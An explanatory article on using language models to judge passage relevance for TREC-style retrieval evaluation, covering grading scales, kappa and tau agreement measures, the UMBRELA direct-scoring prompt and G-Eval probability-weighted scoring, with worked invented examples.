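# Using language models to judge the relevance of retrieved documents: direct scores, G-Eval-style steps and nugget rubrics

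## Relevance judgments and how a judge is checked

Information retrieval is the study of how to find, in a large collection of texts, the ones that meet the need behind a query. A relevance judgment is a label for how well a text meets that need. Researchers and search companies use these labels to compare systems, and for decades people assigned nearly all of them. Language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, now assign many of them. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) report in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* that Microsoft's search engine Bing has used language models, alongside expert human labellers, for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. They estimate that GPT-4 produces labels ten times as fast as typical crowd workers, at a twentieth of the cost.

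An assessor is a person who assigns relevance labels. A judge is a language model, together with its written instructions (the prompt), that does the same job. To test whether a judge can replace an assessor, researchers mostly use Cohen's kappa, which compares the labels, and Kendall's tau, which compares the rankings of search systems that the labels produce. Competent people often disagree with each other about relevance, so neither number means much without knowing how often they do.

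### From a query to a score

Researchers usually compare a new search system with an old one using a fixed corpus, a set of queries, and labels for how relevant documents are to each query. *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation* (Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin, 2024) traces this method to the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s, when collections were small enough for assessors to review every document for every query.

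Modern collections are far too big for that. Many of the standard ones come from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, a yearly evaluation exercise that the US standards institute NIST organises. Each TREC track sets a task, and research teams submit runs. A run is the ranked results that one system returns for all the queries. The passage task in *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020) had 8.8 million passages and 43 test queries, which makes about 378 million query-passage pairs.

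Pooling reduces the number of texts that assessors have to read. The organisers merge the top results from every run and give the assessors only that pool. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2019 pool, which held the top ten texts from each system plus 100 more per query that a tool called HiCAL collected. The assessors had a little over 9,000 passages to label.

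Documents outside the pool count as not relevant. This assumption is often harmless, since NIST slides describe the labels from deep pools over diverse search engines as "essentially complete". It fails when the pool is too narrow. If every pooled run used BM25, a classic keyword-matching formula, more of the results from later BM25-based systems would already be labelled, and those systems would score higher for it, as Upadhyay and colleagues point out. The assumption also fails when the corpus is too large for the pool. The 2021 Deep Learning track moved to a corpus of roughly 138 million passages, and according to Parry and colleagues, NIST now discourages use of that year's collection because of pooling bias. Researchers still test judges on it, so those results deserve a little extra caution.

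### The four grades, and two passages about goldfish

Assessors in the Deep Learning tracks label each passage on a scale from 0 to 3:

- **3, perfectly relevant:** the passage is devoted to the query and has the exact answer.
- **2, highly relevant:** there is some answer, but it is unclear or buried in other material.
- **1, related:** the passage looks connected to the query but leaves it unanswered.
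- **0, irrelevant:** the passage is about something else entirely.

The wording is the same in *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (2025) and *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025), but it changed slightly for the 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation. In the version given in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), a passage with a partial answer can earn a 3 if it is dedicated to the query, so a 3 was a bit easier to get in 2024 than in 2019.

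One of the 2019 queries was "do goldfish grow". Here are two passages that a system might return for it, both invented:

> **Passage A (invented).** Goldfish keep growing for years. A fish that measures 3 centimetres in the shop can grow past 20 centimetres in a roomy pond.

> **Passage B (invented).** Goldfish are popular pets. People in China first bred them from carp, choosing the fish with the brightest colours.

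Passage A earns a 3. Passage B is about goldfish and leaves the question open, so it earns a 1.

Many statistics require yes-or-no labels, so the grades have to be split into relevant and not relevant. For passages, grades 2 and 3 count as relevant, and grades 0 and 1 do not. The download page for NIST's *TREC 2019* data has a warning about this, because the document task of the same year counted grades 1 to 3 as relevant and the standard scoring software needs a special setting for passages. Upadhyay and colleagues report that the 2019 passage labels include 2,501 passages at grade 2 or 3 and another 1,601 at grade 1. Counting grade 1 as relevant would therefore enlarge the relevant set by almost two thirds, adding passages like B.

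The main measure in these tracks, nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results), uses the full scale. Each result earns a gain that depends on its label, and results lower down the list have their gain discounted:

$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

In the simplest version, $g_i$ is the label of the result at rank $i$. Dividing a ranking's DCG by the DCG of the best possible ordering gives nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. If A and B were the only labelled passages with any gain, ranking A first and B second would give a DCG of 3 + 0.63 = 3.63, the maximum, and an nDCG of 1. Reversing them would give a DCG of 1 + 1.89 = 2.89 and an nDCG of 0.80. The system's score is its average nDCG over all queries.

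Passage B adds to the total even though the binary cutoff counts it as not relevant. A judge that confuses grades 0 and 1 can therefore change nDCG without lowering its binary agreement with the assessor. The lower grades are still worth keeping. *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents* (Voorhees, 2001) found that TREC assessors often chose different pages as the best one for a query, so scores based on the best page alone varied widely between assessors. Discounted cumulative gain was more stable because it uses every grade.

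### On topic, answering, supporting

It is easy to confuse whether a passage is on topic with whether it answers the query. Passage B is on topic but does not answer the query, and a judge that gives higher scores for words shared with the query will tend to accept it.

Whether a passage supports a particular statement is another separate question. It arises mainly in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system retrieves passages and a language model writes an answer that cites them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares each sentence of such an answer with the passage it cites and assigns one of three levels. Full support means that the passage backs everything in the sentence, partial support means that it backs only some of it, and no support means that it backs none of it. One test in the paper's instructions is to put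 "according to the citation" in front of the statement and ask whether the result is accurate.

That test doesn't use the query, so a passage's support for a statement can differ from its relevance to the query. Passage B fully supports the statement "People in China first bred goldfish", but scores only 1 for the query "do goldfish grow". Passage A scores 3 for the query but doesn't support that statement at all. It partially supports the statement "A goldfish can pass 20 centimetres and live for 25 years", because it covers the length but doesn't mention lifespan. Good performance on relevance therefore doesn't show that a judge can check citations.

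"Relevant" has meant different things in different TREC tasks. Thomas and colleagues used TREC-Robust 2004, whose assessors imagined writing a report on the topic and marked a document relevant if they would use any of its information. A document mainly about the topic got the top grade. This grading is closer to a test of whether a document is on topic than the Deep Learning scale is, so agreement figures from the two collections are for somewhat different tasks.

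### Cohen's kappa: do the labels match?

The obvious way to check a judge is to have it label passages that an assessor has already labelled and count the matches. Raw counts flatter, though, because most passages in a pool are not relevant. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $P_e$ the share one would expect if the judge and the assessor kept their overall rates of "relevant" but handed the labels out independently. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and negative values are worse than chance.

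Take 100 invented passages with binary labels:

| | Judge: relevant | Judge: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessor: relevant** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **Assessor: not relevant** | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The labels match on 16 + 56 = 72 passages, so observed agreement is 0.72. The assessor marked 20% of the passages relevant and the judge 40%. By chance, both would mark a passage relevant 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 of the time and not relevant 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.56. Kappa is (0.72 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.36.

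A judge that marks every passage not relevant would match the assessor on 80 of the 100 passages, more than the previous judge, but its kappa would be 0. This is why researchers rarely report raw agreement alone.

Kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. In the table, 24 passages were accepted only by the judge and 4 only by the assessor, so the judge is too lenient, as language models tend to be. If the two counts were swapped, the judge would be too strict, but kappa would still be 0.36. On the four-point scale, ordinary kappa also ignores the size of a disagreement, so a 2 in place of a 3 counts the same as a 0 in place of a 3. This is one reason four-grade kappas are lower than binary ones.

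The formula for kappa also varies. *Assessing relevance*, a textbook page from the Stanford NLP Group, pools the two sets of totals before calculating chance agreement, which would change the 0.36 above to 0.33. As a rule of thumb, it treats values above 0.8 as good, 0.67 to 0.8 as fair, and anything lower as a dubious basis for evaluation. It places agreement between people on relevance in the fair band, which looks optimistic next to the figures other researchers have collected. A judge with a kappa of 0.5 should not fail for missing a standard that human assessors mostly miss too.

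### Kendall's tau: do the systems come out in the same order?

Most users of a test collection don't care about any single label. They want to know which system is better. So the second check scores every run twice, once with the assessor's labels and once with the judge's, and compares the two league tables. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of systems and asks whether both tables put them in the same order:

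$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose four systems rank W, X, Y, Z under the assessor's labels and W, Y, X, Z under the judge's. Of the six pairs of systems, five keep their order and one, X and Y, flips. Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

With only four systems, a single flipped pair lowers tau sharply. The 2019 passage task had 36 runs, which make 630 pairs, so a tau of 0.90 corresponds to about 32 flipped pairs, or 5%. Upadhyay and colleagues deleted 90% of the labels at grades 1 to 3 from three Deep Learning collections, counted the missing labels as not relevant, and ranked the runs again. Tau against the full labels fell to 0.62 for 2019, 0.72 for 2020 and 0.51 for 2021. A tau in the 0.60s can therefore occur even when most of the useful labels are missing.

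Tau can be high while kappa is modest. Each system's score averages over dozens of queries, so scattered errors partly cancel, and a judge that is equally lenient towards every system raises all the scores without changing their order. Errors that favour some systems over others don't cancel in this way. Tau also weights a swap of the two best systems the same as a swap of the two worst. Thomas and colleagues therefore add a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, arguing that an experimenter would look seriously at perhaps the top three or four systems.

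### How far people agree with each other

The most common point of comparison comes from TREC-6, a 1990s evaluation in which a second group of people labelled documents independently of the official assessors. In *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) report a kappa of 0.52 between the two sets of binary labels and a tau of 0.8956 between the resulting rankings of runs. They suggest a minimum tau of 0.9 for a judge meant to replace people.

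The two groups of people agreed only moderately on individual documents but ranked the systems almost identically, which is the main lesson of this literature. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, drew the same conclusion from NIST's own tests and argued that TREC collections can therefore be trusted to compare systems. But a threshold of 0.9 is probably lenient. Thomas and colleagues cite a tau of 0.94 over 33 runs from Voorhees's work, and a NIST slide titled *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports a mean of 0.96 for label sets with one judge per item.

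Kappas between people range more widely. Thomas and colleagues cite values of 0.24 to 0.52 for crowd workers who relabelled TREC-Robust documents, 0.58 for workers in a controlled laboratory on the same task, and 0.41 for a medical collection. They also cite a study in which assessors who saw a document a second time gave it the same label only 52% of the time, so some of the apparent disagreement between people comes from individual assessors being inconsistent.

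For the Deep Learning data, the best evidence comes from Parry and colleagues, who had eight retrieval academics relabel passages from the 2019 track, with two academics assigned to each query. Binary kappa was 0.28 to 0.31 between the newcomers and the original labels, and 0.34 to 0.47 among the newcomers. With all four grades, kappa against the original labels fell to between 0.11 and 0.19. These values are probably lower than a full pool would give, because the sample contained few passages with an original grade of 0, where agreement is easiest. Even so, the invented judge's kappa of 0.36 is comparable to the binary values for these academics.

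The annotators disagreed partly because these queries, unlike older TREC topics, came without a paragraph describing what the searcher wanted. "Dog day afternoon meaning", for example, could refer to a phrase or a film. For "is cdg airport in main paris", one annotator gave credit to passages that only placed the airport near Paris, while the other rejected most of them. Nine passages went from a 0 in the original labels to a 3 in the new ones. This happened with "do goldfish grow", where a passage can describe the growth of "it" or "they" without naming the fish. Some annotators inferred the subject from context, while others held that a passage has to make sense by itself.

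Rankings from the new labels alone were still close to the official system ranking, with a tau of 0.88. However, runs in which GPT-4o reordered BM25's results fell significantly under the new labels, which the overall tau does not show. Parry and colleagues also scored the annotators as if they were search engines, using their grades to rank passages. The annotators reached an nDCG@10 of about 0.81 under the original labels, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 for the best current systems. Above the annotators' level, a higher score may only mean a closer fit to the original assessor's reading of the query.

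If a model judge and a human assessor match on 80% of labels, Thomas and colleagues observe, the other 20% could be the model's errors, the assessor's, or some of each. At Bing, they collected labels from the searchers themselves, at or near the time of the search, and measured both the models and the hired labellers against those. That can't be done for TREC's Deep Learning queries, which came from Bing's logs, because nobody can now ask the person who typed "do goldfish grow" what they wanted to know.

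## Direct scoring: one prompt, one label

In direct scoring, the judge model takes one query and one passage and returns one label. The prompt can be a single sentence or most of a page, but the output is a yes, a no or a number. Each passage requires one model call that generates almost no text, which keeps compute low.

### A yes/no question

The simplest prompt asks the model whether a passage is relevant. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, tried two such prompts early that year. The shorter one, for queries from the 2021 Deep Learning track, told the model to "indicate if the passage is relevant for the question" and didn't define relevance. The longer one, for TREC-8, an older collection of full documents, cast the model as an expert TREC assessor and included TREC's own condition that a document is relevant if it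 has information that would help with the need behind the topic.

On TREC-8, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 agreed with the assessors on 90% of the non-relevant documents but only 47% of the relevant ones, for a kappa of 0.38. YouChat, a chatbot built into a search engine, had a kappa of 0.07. On the Deep Learning passages, kappa was 0.40 for GPT-3.5 and 0.49 for YouChat. A yes/no judge that is too strict on one collection can be too lenient on another. YouChat was too strict on TREC-8, but on the Deep Learning passages it accepted 96 of 100 passages with the top grade and about half of those with a grade of 0.

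Those samples held equal numbers of passages from each grade. For a more realistic test, Faggioli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label the whole 2021 pool of 10,828 passages, using a longer prompt with four grades and five worked examples. This cost about $112. Binary kappa was 0.26, and the model was stricter than the assessors, giving 2,695 passages a grade of 2 or 3, compared with their 3,427. The best run still ranked first, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings of runs was 0.86. But only 69% of pairs of runs differed significantly in nDCG@10 under the model's labels, compared with 74% under the assessors' labels.

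### The graded prompt tested at Bing

Thomas and colleagues built a longer prompt and measured which parts of it helped. Every version included the query, the web page, a scale from 0 to 2 and an instruction to imagine writing a report on the topic. They tried every combination of five optional parts, which made 32 prompts. They ran each prompt with an in-house version of GPT-4 on the same 3,000 documents from TREC-Robust.

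| Optional part | What it added | Average change in kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A line calling the model a search quality rater | −0.04 |
| Description | A sentence on what the searcher wanted | +0.01 |
| Narrative | A paragraph on what should count as relevant | +0.06 |
| Aspects | Separate scores for topicality and trustworthiness before the overall score | +0.21 |
| Multiple judges | An instruction to simulate five raters | −0.13 |

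The core prompt alone had a kappa of 0.38. Adding only the aspects raised it to 0.60, and the best prompt, with description, narrative and aspects, reached 0.64. The worst prompt, which combined the role line with the simulated raters, got 0.20. The small effects in the table deserve little weight, because rewording the best prompt without changing its design produced kappas from 0.50 to 0.72.

The aspects clearly helped, but it is less clear why. The prompt didn't define topicality or trustworthiness, and Thomas and colleagues suspect that the gain came from scoring in steps, whatever the aspects were. With the best prompt, GPT-4 was again stricter than the assessors, marking 44% of the documents not relevant compared with their 33%. It was right about 94% of the documents it called relevant and 68% of those it rejected.

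Bing uses a different, private prompt in production. Judged against real searchers' preferences, its labels were 28% more accurate than those of typical crowd workers, while labels from Microsoft's own employees were 24% more accurate than the crowd workers'. Thomas and colleagues also report that retraining parts of Bing's ranker on the model's labels produced roughly six months' worth of improvement in one step. Nobody outside Microsoft can check these figures. Trained assessors still relabel a sample every week, and when there are large disagreements, the model is right about as often as they are.

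### UMBRELA, part by part

Microsoft released no software with this work. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the method as a free toolkit called *UMBRELA* ("UMbrela is the Bing RELevance Assessor"). It has become the standard direct-scoring judge in retrieval research, and the TREC 2024 RAG track used it. The toolkit's prompt has no worked examples and fits on half a page.

The prompt doesn't give the model a role, which fits the finding that a role line did slight harm. It opens by telling the model to score a query and a passage. Basic, a second prompt in the same toolkit, does begin by addressing the model as an expert judge.

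**Scale.** The prompt gives the four Deep Learning grades almost word for word. A paragraph headed "Important Instruction" then describes them again in other terms. A passage gets a 1 if it is somewhat related to the topic, a 2 if it has something very important on the topic plus extra information, and a 3 if it "only and entirely refers to the topic". The two sets of definitions can lead to different grades for the same passage, because the first depends on whether the passage answers the query and the second on how much of it is on topic.

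Under this prompt, the model should consider the intent behind the search, measure how well the passage matches it (M) and how trustworthy the passage is (T), and weigh the two into a final score (O). The prompt doesn't define trustworthiness or specify the weights. The assessors' scale doesn't include trustworthiness, so a model that gives T much weight could produce labels that differ from theirs.

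**Output.** The model should write "##final score:" and a whole number, with no reasoning.

The letters M, T and O come from the Bing prompt, which required the model to write out all three scores. UMBRELA's output format includes only O. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) describes intent and trustworthiness as considerations that the prompt suggests and the model combines into a single judgment. The label therefore doesn't show whether either one affected it. It is also unclear how much of the 0.21 gain from aspects applies to UMBRELA, since GPT-4 achieved it when writing out the aspect scores first.

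UMBRELA also gives the model less information about the query than the Bing prompt does. Thomas and colleagues' best prompt is called DNA, for description, narrative and aspects, and UMBRELA keeps the name. But Deep Learning queries have no description or narrative, so the model gets only the query and the passage.

We can work through the prompt by hand with the two invented goldfish passages. Someone who types "do goldfish grow" probably wants to know whether a pet fish will get bigger, and perhaps by how much. Passage A covers this, so its match with the intent is high. It names no source, but nothing in it looks doubtful, and the output should be "##final score: 3". Passage B gives the history of goldfish breeding and says nothing about growth. Under the first set of definitions, it is related but doesn't answer the query, so the output should be "##final score: 1". Under the second set,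 a judge that took the topic to be goldfish in general could defend a 3, because the whole passage is about goldfish.

### The 2024 validation with GPT-4o

Upadhyay and colleagues ran the prompt with OpenAI's GPT-4o on the passages that NIST's assessors had labelled for five years of the Deep Learning track. They set the temperature to 0 so that the model would return its most probable answer. For 2022 and 2023, they first removed near-duplicate passages.

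| Track | Kappa, four grades | Kappa, binary | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 2020 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 2021 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 2022 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 2023 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

The binary values are close to the agreement of 0.52 between two groups of people at TREC-6. Tau is above the suggested minimum of 0.9 in three of the five years and just below it in 2019.

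Agreement varied a lot by grade. GPT-4o matched the assessor's label on about 75% of the passages graded 0, 50% of the 1s, 30% of the 2s and 45% of the 3s. It also tended to give higher grades than GPT-3.5 had. Over the first three years, according to Arabzadeh and Clarke, UMBRELA gave 3,063 top grades, compared with 2,429 from the assessors, and about 15,000 zeros, compared with their roughly 17,000.

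Some of the disagreements seem to be the assessors' mistakes. For the query "what is the daily life of thai people", an assessor gave a 3 to a passage about the colours and stripes of the Thai flag, and GPT-4o gave it a 0. Upadhyay and colleagues agree with GPT-4o. They found this case by spot-checking, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

### The same prompt on other models

Farzi and Dietz tested the UMBRELA prompt with other models. They compared two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, with the smaller LLaMA-3-8B and FLAN-T5-large, which has under a billion parameters. They took the GPT-4o results from the original validation.

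| Judge model | 2019: four grades | 2019: binary | 2019: tau | 2020: four grades | 2020: binary | 2020: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.72 |

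DeepSeek V3 did as well as GPT-4o, so the method doesn't depend on one company's model. The labels got worse quickly with weaker models. On a four-grade scale, FLAN-T5-large agreed with the assessors barely more than expected by chance, but ranking the 2019 runs by its labels still gave a tau of 0.86 against the assessors' ranking.

Farzi and Dietz conclude that a small model may be enough to rank systems, but that anyone who needs the individual labels, for instance to train a search system, should use a large one. Their advice about individual labels is sound, but their view of small models is optimistic, given that the smallest model fell to 0.72 the following year.

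On the 2023 data, GPT-4o's figures aren't directly comparable with the other models' figures, because GPT-4o's cover 82 queries and the others cover only 25.

Smaller models also had trouble with the output format. LLaMA-3-8B often wrote out M, T and O, or a bare number, and in just under 2% of cases the software could not parse its output and recorded a 0. Anyone running UMBRELA on a small model should count these cases, because the recorded labels don't distinguish them from passages that the model scored 0.

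### Tests with 2026 models

Newer, more capable models agree with the assessors about as well as GPT-4o did. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) ran the UMBRELA prompt on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. They also gave both models the usual share of each grade and labelled example passages from other queries. On the 2021 track, binary kappa was 0.51 for Sonnet and 0.49 for Haiku, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o using the prompt alone. Tau was between 0.90 and 0.95 for both models on the 2019 to 2021 tracks, also close to GPT-4o's results. The researchers held back some passages from the test, so small differences from the 2024 figures are not meaningful.

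The most likely explanation is that the official labels set the limit. If a second group of trained people would reach a kappa of around 0.5, a judge that already scores 0.5 can improve little on this measure, however capable it is. Judges still make real errors, though. For the query "what is the name of a baby nurse", Sonnet gave a 2 to a passage saying that the name Fatima means "baby's nurse", while the assessor gave it a 0. Tau was also lower and less stable among the ten best runs of each year for every automatic method that Agichtein and colleagues tried.

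A newer model can match assessors' grades much less often than its predecessor. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, ran the unchanged prompt on 23 versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models. On the 2019 track, GPT-4o Mini gave exactly the assessor's grade to 55.8% of passages, while its successor, GPT-5 Mini, did so for 35.6%. Gemini Flash rose from 42.7% in version 2.5 to 48.3% in version 3.6, then fell to 46.7% in version 3.8. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had the highest score at 58.1%, and two later Qwen releases scored lower.

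These percentages can mislead because exact match doesn't correct for chance. About 56% of the labels in the 2019 pool are 0, so a judge that answered 0 every time would have beaten nearly every model in the test. Exact match favors strict judges, so part of GPT-5 Mini's fall may only reflect that it gave more high grades. Its correlation with the assessors' grades fell far less, from 0.61 to 0.56. Extra high grades would do limited damage to a ranking of systems but a lot of damage to a pipeline that keeps every passage graded 2 or higher.

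Yu and colleagues also examined, for Gemini Flash only, why newer versions misgraded passages that older ones had graded correctly. Gemini 3.8 Flash sorted these losses by cause, with a manual check of 50 cases. In 31% of the losses, the newer version gave too much weight to one keyword or constraint. In another 14%, it applied the criteria too strictly. Small updates did less harm than large ones, and the update from version 3.7 to 3.8 lost only 2.3%. They advise checking the prompt against human labels again at every model update, which seems right.

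The Bing prompt has held up better on its original collection, TREC-Robust. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) reran it there with a range of open models. All but two matched or beat the original kappa of 0.64, and the best reached 0.80. Memorization could explain some of this, because TREC-Robust's labels have been public for about two decades and may be in recent models' training data. Faggioli and colleagues chose the 2021 track partly because its labels came out after GPT-3.5's training data ended, but none of the 2026 tests has that protection.

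### What a single label leaves out

Judges have the most trouble with the middle of the scale. The prompt sets no lower limit for "Related" and doesn't say how unclear an answer must be to get a 2 instead of a 3, so each model applies its own cutoffs. Keller and colleagues had four open models judge the 2019 passages from the query alone. The models graded 71% of them 1 or higher, compared with 44% for the assessors.

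Spelling out the searcher's need helps somewhat. When Keller and colleagues had a language model write a description and a narrative for each query, the 71% fell to 60%. Agreement with the assessors was harder to improve. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, four-grade kappa on the 2019 track was 0.41 from the bare query and 0.37 with a description and narrative written from the query alone. Kappa rose to 0.46 only when the model writing the description and narrative had also seen one relevant and one non-relevant passage, which somebody had to judge first. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was still too lenient even with 16 labelled passages per query, and its grades on the 2021 track averaged a quarter of a grade above the assessors'.

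A single label also doesn't record which part of the need the passage met. Farzi and Dietz print the output of four models for the query "what are best foods to lower cholesterol" and a passage on dietary fibre. The passage lists oat bran, beans and other sources of soluble fibre, says that soluble fibre lowers cholesterol, and then discusses insoluble fibre. The assessor gave it a 2, and so did three of the four models. That 2 could mean that the answer is mixed with other material, or that fibre is only one part of a good answer. If a system's top ten results all get a 2, a reader can't tell from the labels whether they cover the whole question or all make the same point.

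Direct scoring also produces ties. The 2019 pool has over 200 passages per query, but UMBRELA has only four labels for them and a yes/no judge has two. Arabzadeh and Clarke took pairs in which the assessors had rated one passage best and the other merely acceptable, and the yes/no prompt, run on GPT-4o, gave both passages the same label 77% of the time. Two systems that order a tied pair differently get the same score, although one of them did better. The model computes a probability for every grade before it writes one, and these probabilities contain some of the detail that the label leaves out. At a temperature of 0, the model outputs only the most probable grade, so a passage that was almost as likely to get a 3 gets the same 2 as a passage for which every other grade was very unlikely.

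## G-Eval-style scoring: written steps and weighted scores

G-Eval, a method from Microsoft researchers, averages all the possible grades into one score, weighting each grade by the probability the model assigns to it. Direct scoring discards these probabilities. G-Eval also gives the judge a list of evaluation steps that the model wrote beforehand. A judge can use either part alone, and most of the evidence covers them separately.

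### How the original method works

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, designed the method for grading machine-written summaries and chat replies. It has four stages:

1. **Task and criterion.** A person describes the task in a few sentences and defines one quality, such as coherence, on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. **Steps.** The heading "Evaluation Steps:" goes at the end of this text, and the model continues with a numbered list. For coherence, the steps were to find the main points of the news article, compare the summary with them, and give a score from 1 to 5. The model writes the list once, and the same list then serves for every summary.
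3. **Form.** The judge gets the description, the criterion, the steps, the article and the summary, followed by a form with one blank for the score.
4. **Weighted score.** Each possible score $s_i$ is multiplied by the probability $p(s_i)$ that the judge gives it, and the products are added up:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

Liu and colleagues call the steps an automatic "chain of thought". That term usually means reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, but in G-Eval the steps are only instructions. The form is labelled "scores ONLY", so the judge writes a number without recording what it found at each step. One published prompt, for grading how engaging a chat reply is, ends its steps with a request for a brief explanation, but the form below them still allows only a score. Many later prompts called G-Eval do ask for written reasons, so their results don't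 carry over to the original method.

The weighting was meant to fix two problems with whole-number scores. On some tasks, the model gave most texts the same score, such as a 3. It also gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties.

GPT-3.5 returned the probability of each score. GPT-4 did not at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated the probabilities by sampling 20 answers for each text at a temperature of 1, which lets the answers vary, and calculating the share of answers with each score. If 9 of the 20 answers are a 2, the estimated probability of a 2 is 0.45.

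Even when a model returns probabilities, they are easy to use only if its answer starts with the score. In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, Benescu and de Jong (2026) asked eight models to reply with only a whole number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to do so for 7,473 of 9,260 passages. In the example they print, it discussed the passage instead.

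### Two more goldfish passages

To use the method for relevance, one can take the four Deep Learning grades as the criterion. The steps might tell the judge to work out what the searcher wants, look for an answer in the passage, check how clear and prominent the answer is, and choose a grade from 0 to 3. Here are two more invented passages for the query "do goldfish grow":

> **Passage C (invented).** Goldfish need clean water, a good filter and plenty of room. Shops sell them young, and the size of the adult fish surprises many owners.

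> **Passage D (invented).** Feed goldfish twice a day with flakes or chopped peas. The fish keep growing for years, so a small tank soon gets crowded. Change a quarter of the water every week.

Passage C implies an answer, and passage D states one in the middle of other advice. A 2 is reasonable for both. Suppose that the judge gives the grades these probabilities, also invented:

| Passage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Likeliest grade | Weighted score |
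|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2 | 1.80 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2 | 2.28 |

For passage C, the sum is 0.05 × 0 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 = 1.80. Direct scoring would give both passages a 2, so a system that ranked C above D would not lower its score. With the weighted scores as gains, and only these two passages in the ranking, that system would get an nDCG of 0.95 instead of 1. If the judge had to estimate the probabilities from 20 samples per passage, D would still score higher than C about 97% of the time.

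*TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally that taking the most likely score gives the same result for many different distributions. A weighted score also loses information. For example, it is 1.5 whether the judge splits its probability evenly between 0 and 3 or between 1 and 2.

Weighted scores also need care when the task requires yes-or-no labels. With a cutoff of 2, passage C would count as not relevant, although the judge gave grades 2 and 3 a combined probability of 0.65. Rounding to the nearest grade would fix this but bring back the tie. A simpler method is to add the probabilities of grades 2 and 3, which gives 0.65 for C and 0.90 for D, and set a cutoff on the sum.

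Weighting adds almost nothing when one grade has nearly all the probability. If a judge gives grades 0 to 3 probabilities of 0.005, 0.005, 0.98 and 0.01, the weighted score is 1.995, which is practically a 2. If you drew 20 samples instead, all of them would be 2 about two-thirds of the time. A judge can still put nearly all the probability on the wrong grade.

### What the original experiments tested

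Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on summaries and dialogue, not on retrieved passages. Their main benchmark, SummEval, has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. Crowd workers and experts graded every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

"Relevance" in SummEval means that a summary keeps the important content of the article and leaves out the rest. This criterion involves no query, so a judge that does well on it may still be poor at matching passages to queries. The experiments came closest to testing support with a separate benchmark on whether an article backs the facts in its summary. The example prompt for that task is a yes/no question without any steps.

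Liu and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time to find out what each contributed. They measured agreement with people mainly by Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1. They calculated both measures from rankings of the summaries of each article, rather than rankings of systems, and averaged the results over all the articles.

| Version, run with GPT-4 on SummEval | Average Spearman | Average Kendall's tau |
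|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.514 | 0.418 |
| Without the steps | 0.500 | 0.407 |
| Without the probability weighting | 0.502 | 0.446 |
| Bare request for a score from 1 to 5 | 0.479 | 0.377 |

The steps and the weighting each added little more than 0.01 to Spearman's correlation. The printed averages don't match the results for the four separate criteria, which average 0.536 for the full method, 0.520 without the steps and 0.519 without the weighting, but the gaps are small either way. Weighting helped more with GPT-3.5, raising the average from 0.346 to 0.401.

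GPT-4 did better on Kendall's tau without the weighting. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, which count as neither agreement nor disagreement. A judge that gives two summaries the same score can't put them in the wrong order, which helps its result on versions of tau that leave tied pairs out of the total. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that the benefit of weighting with GPT-4 depends on the choice of measure.

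### Do the written steps help?

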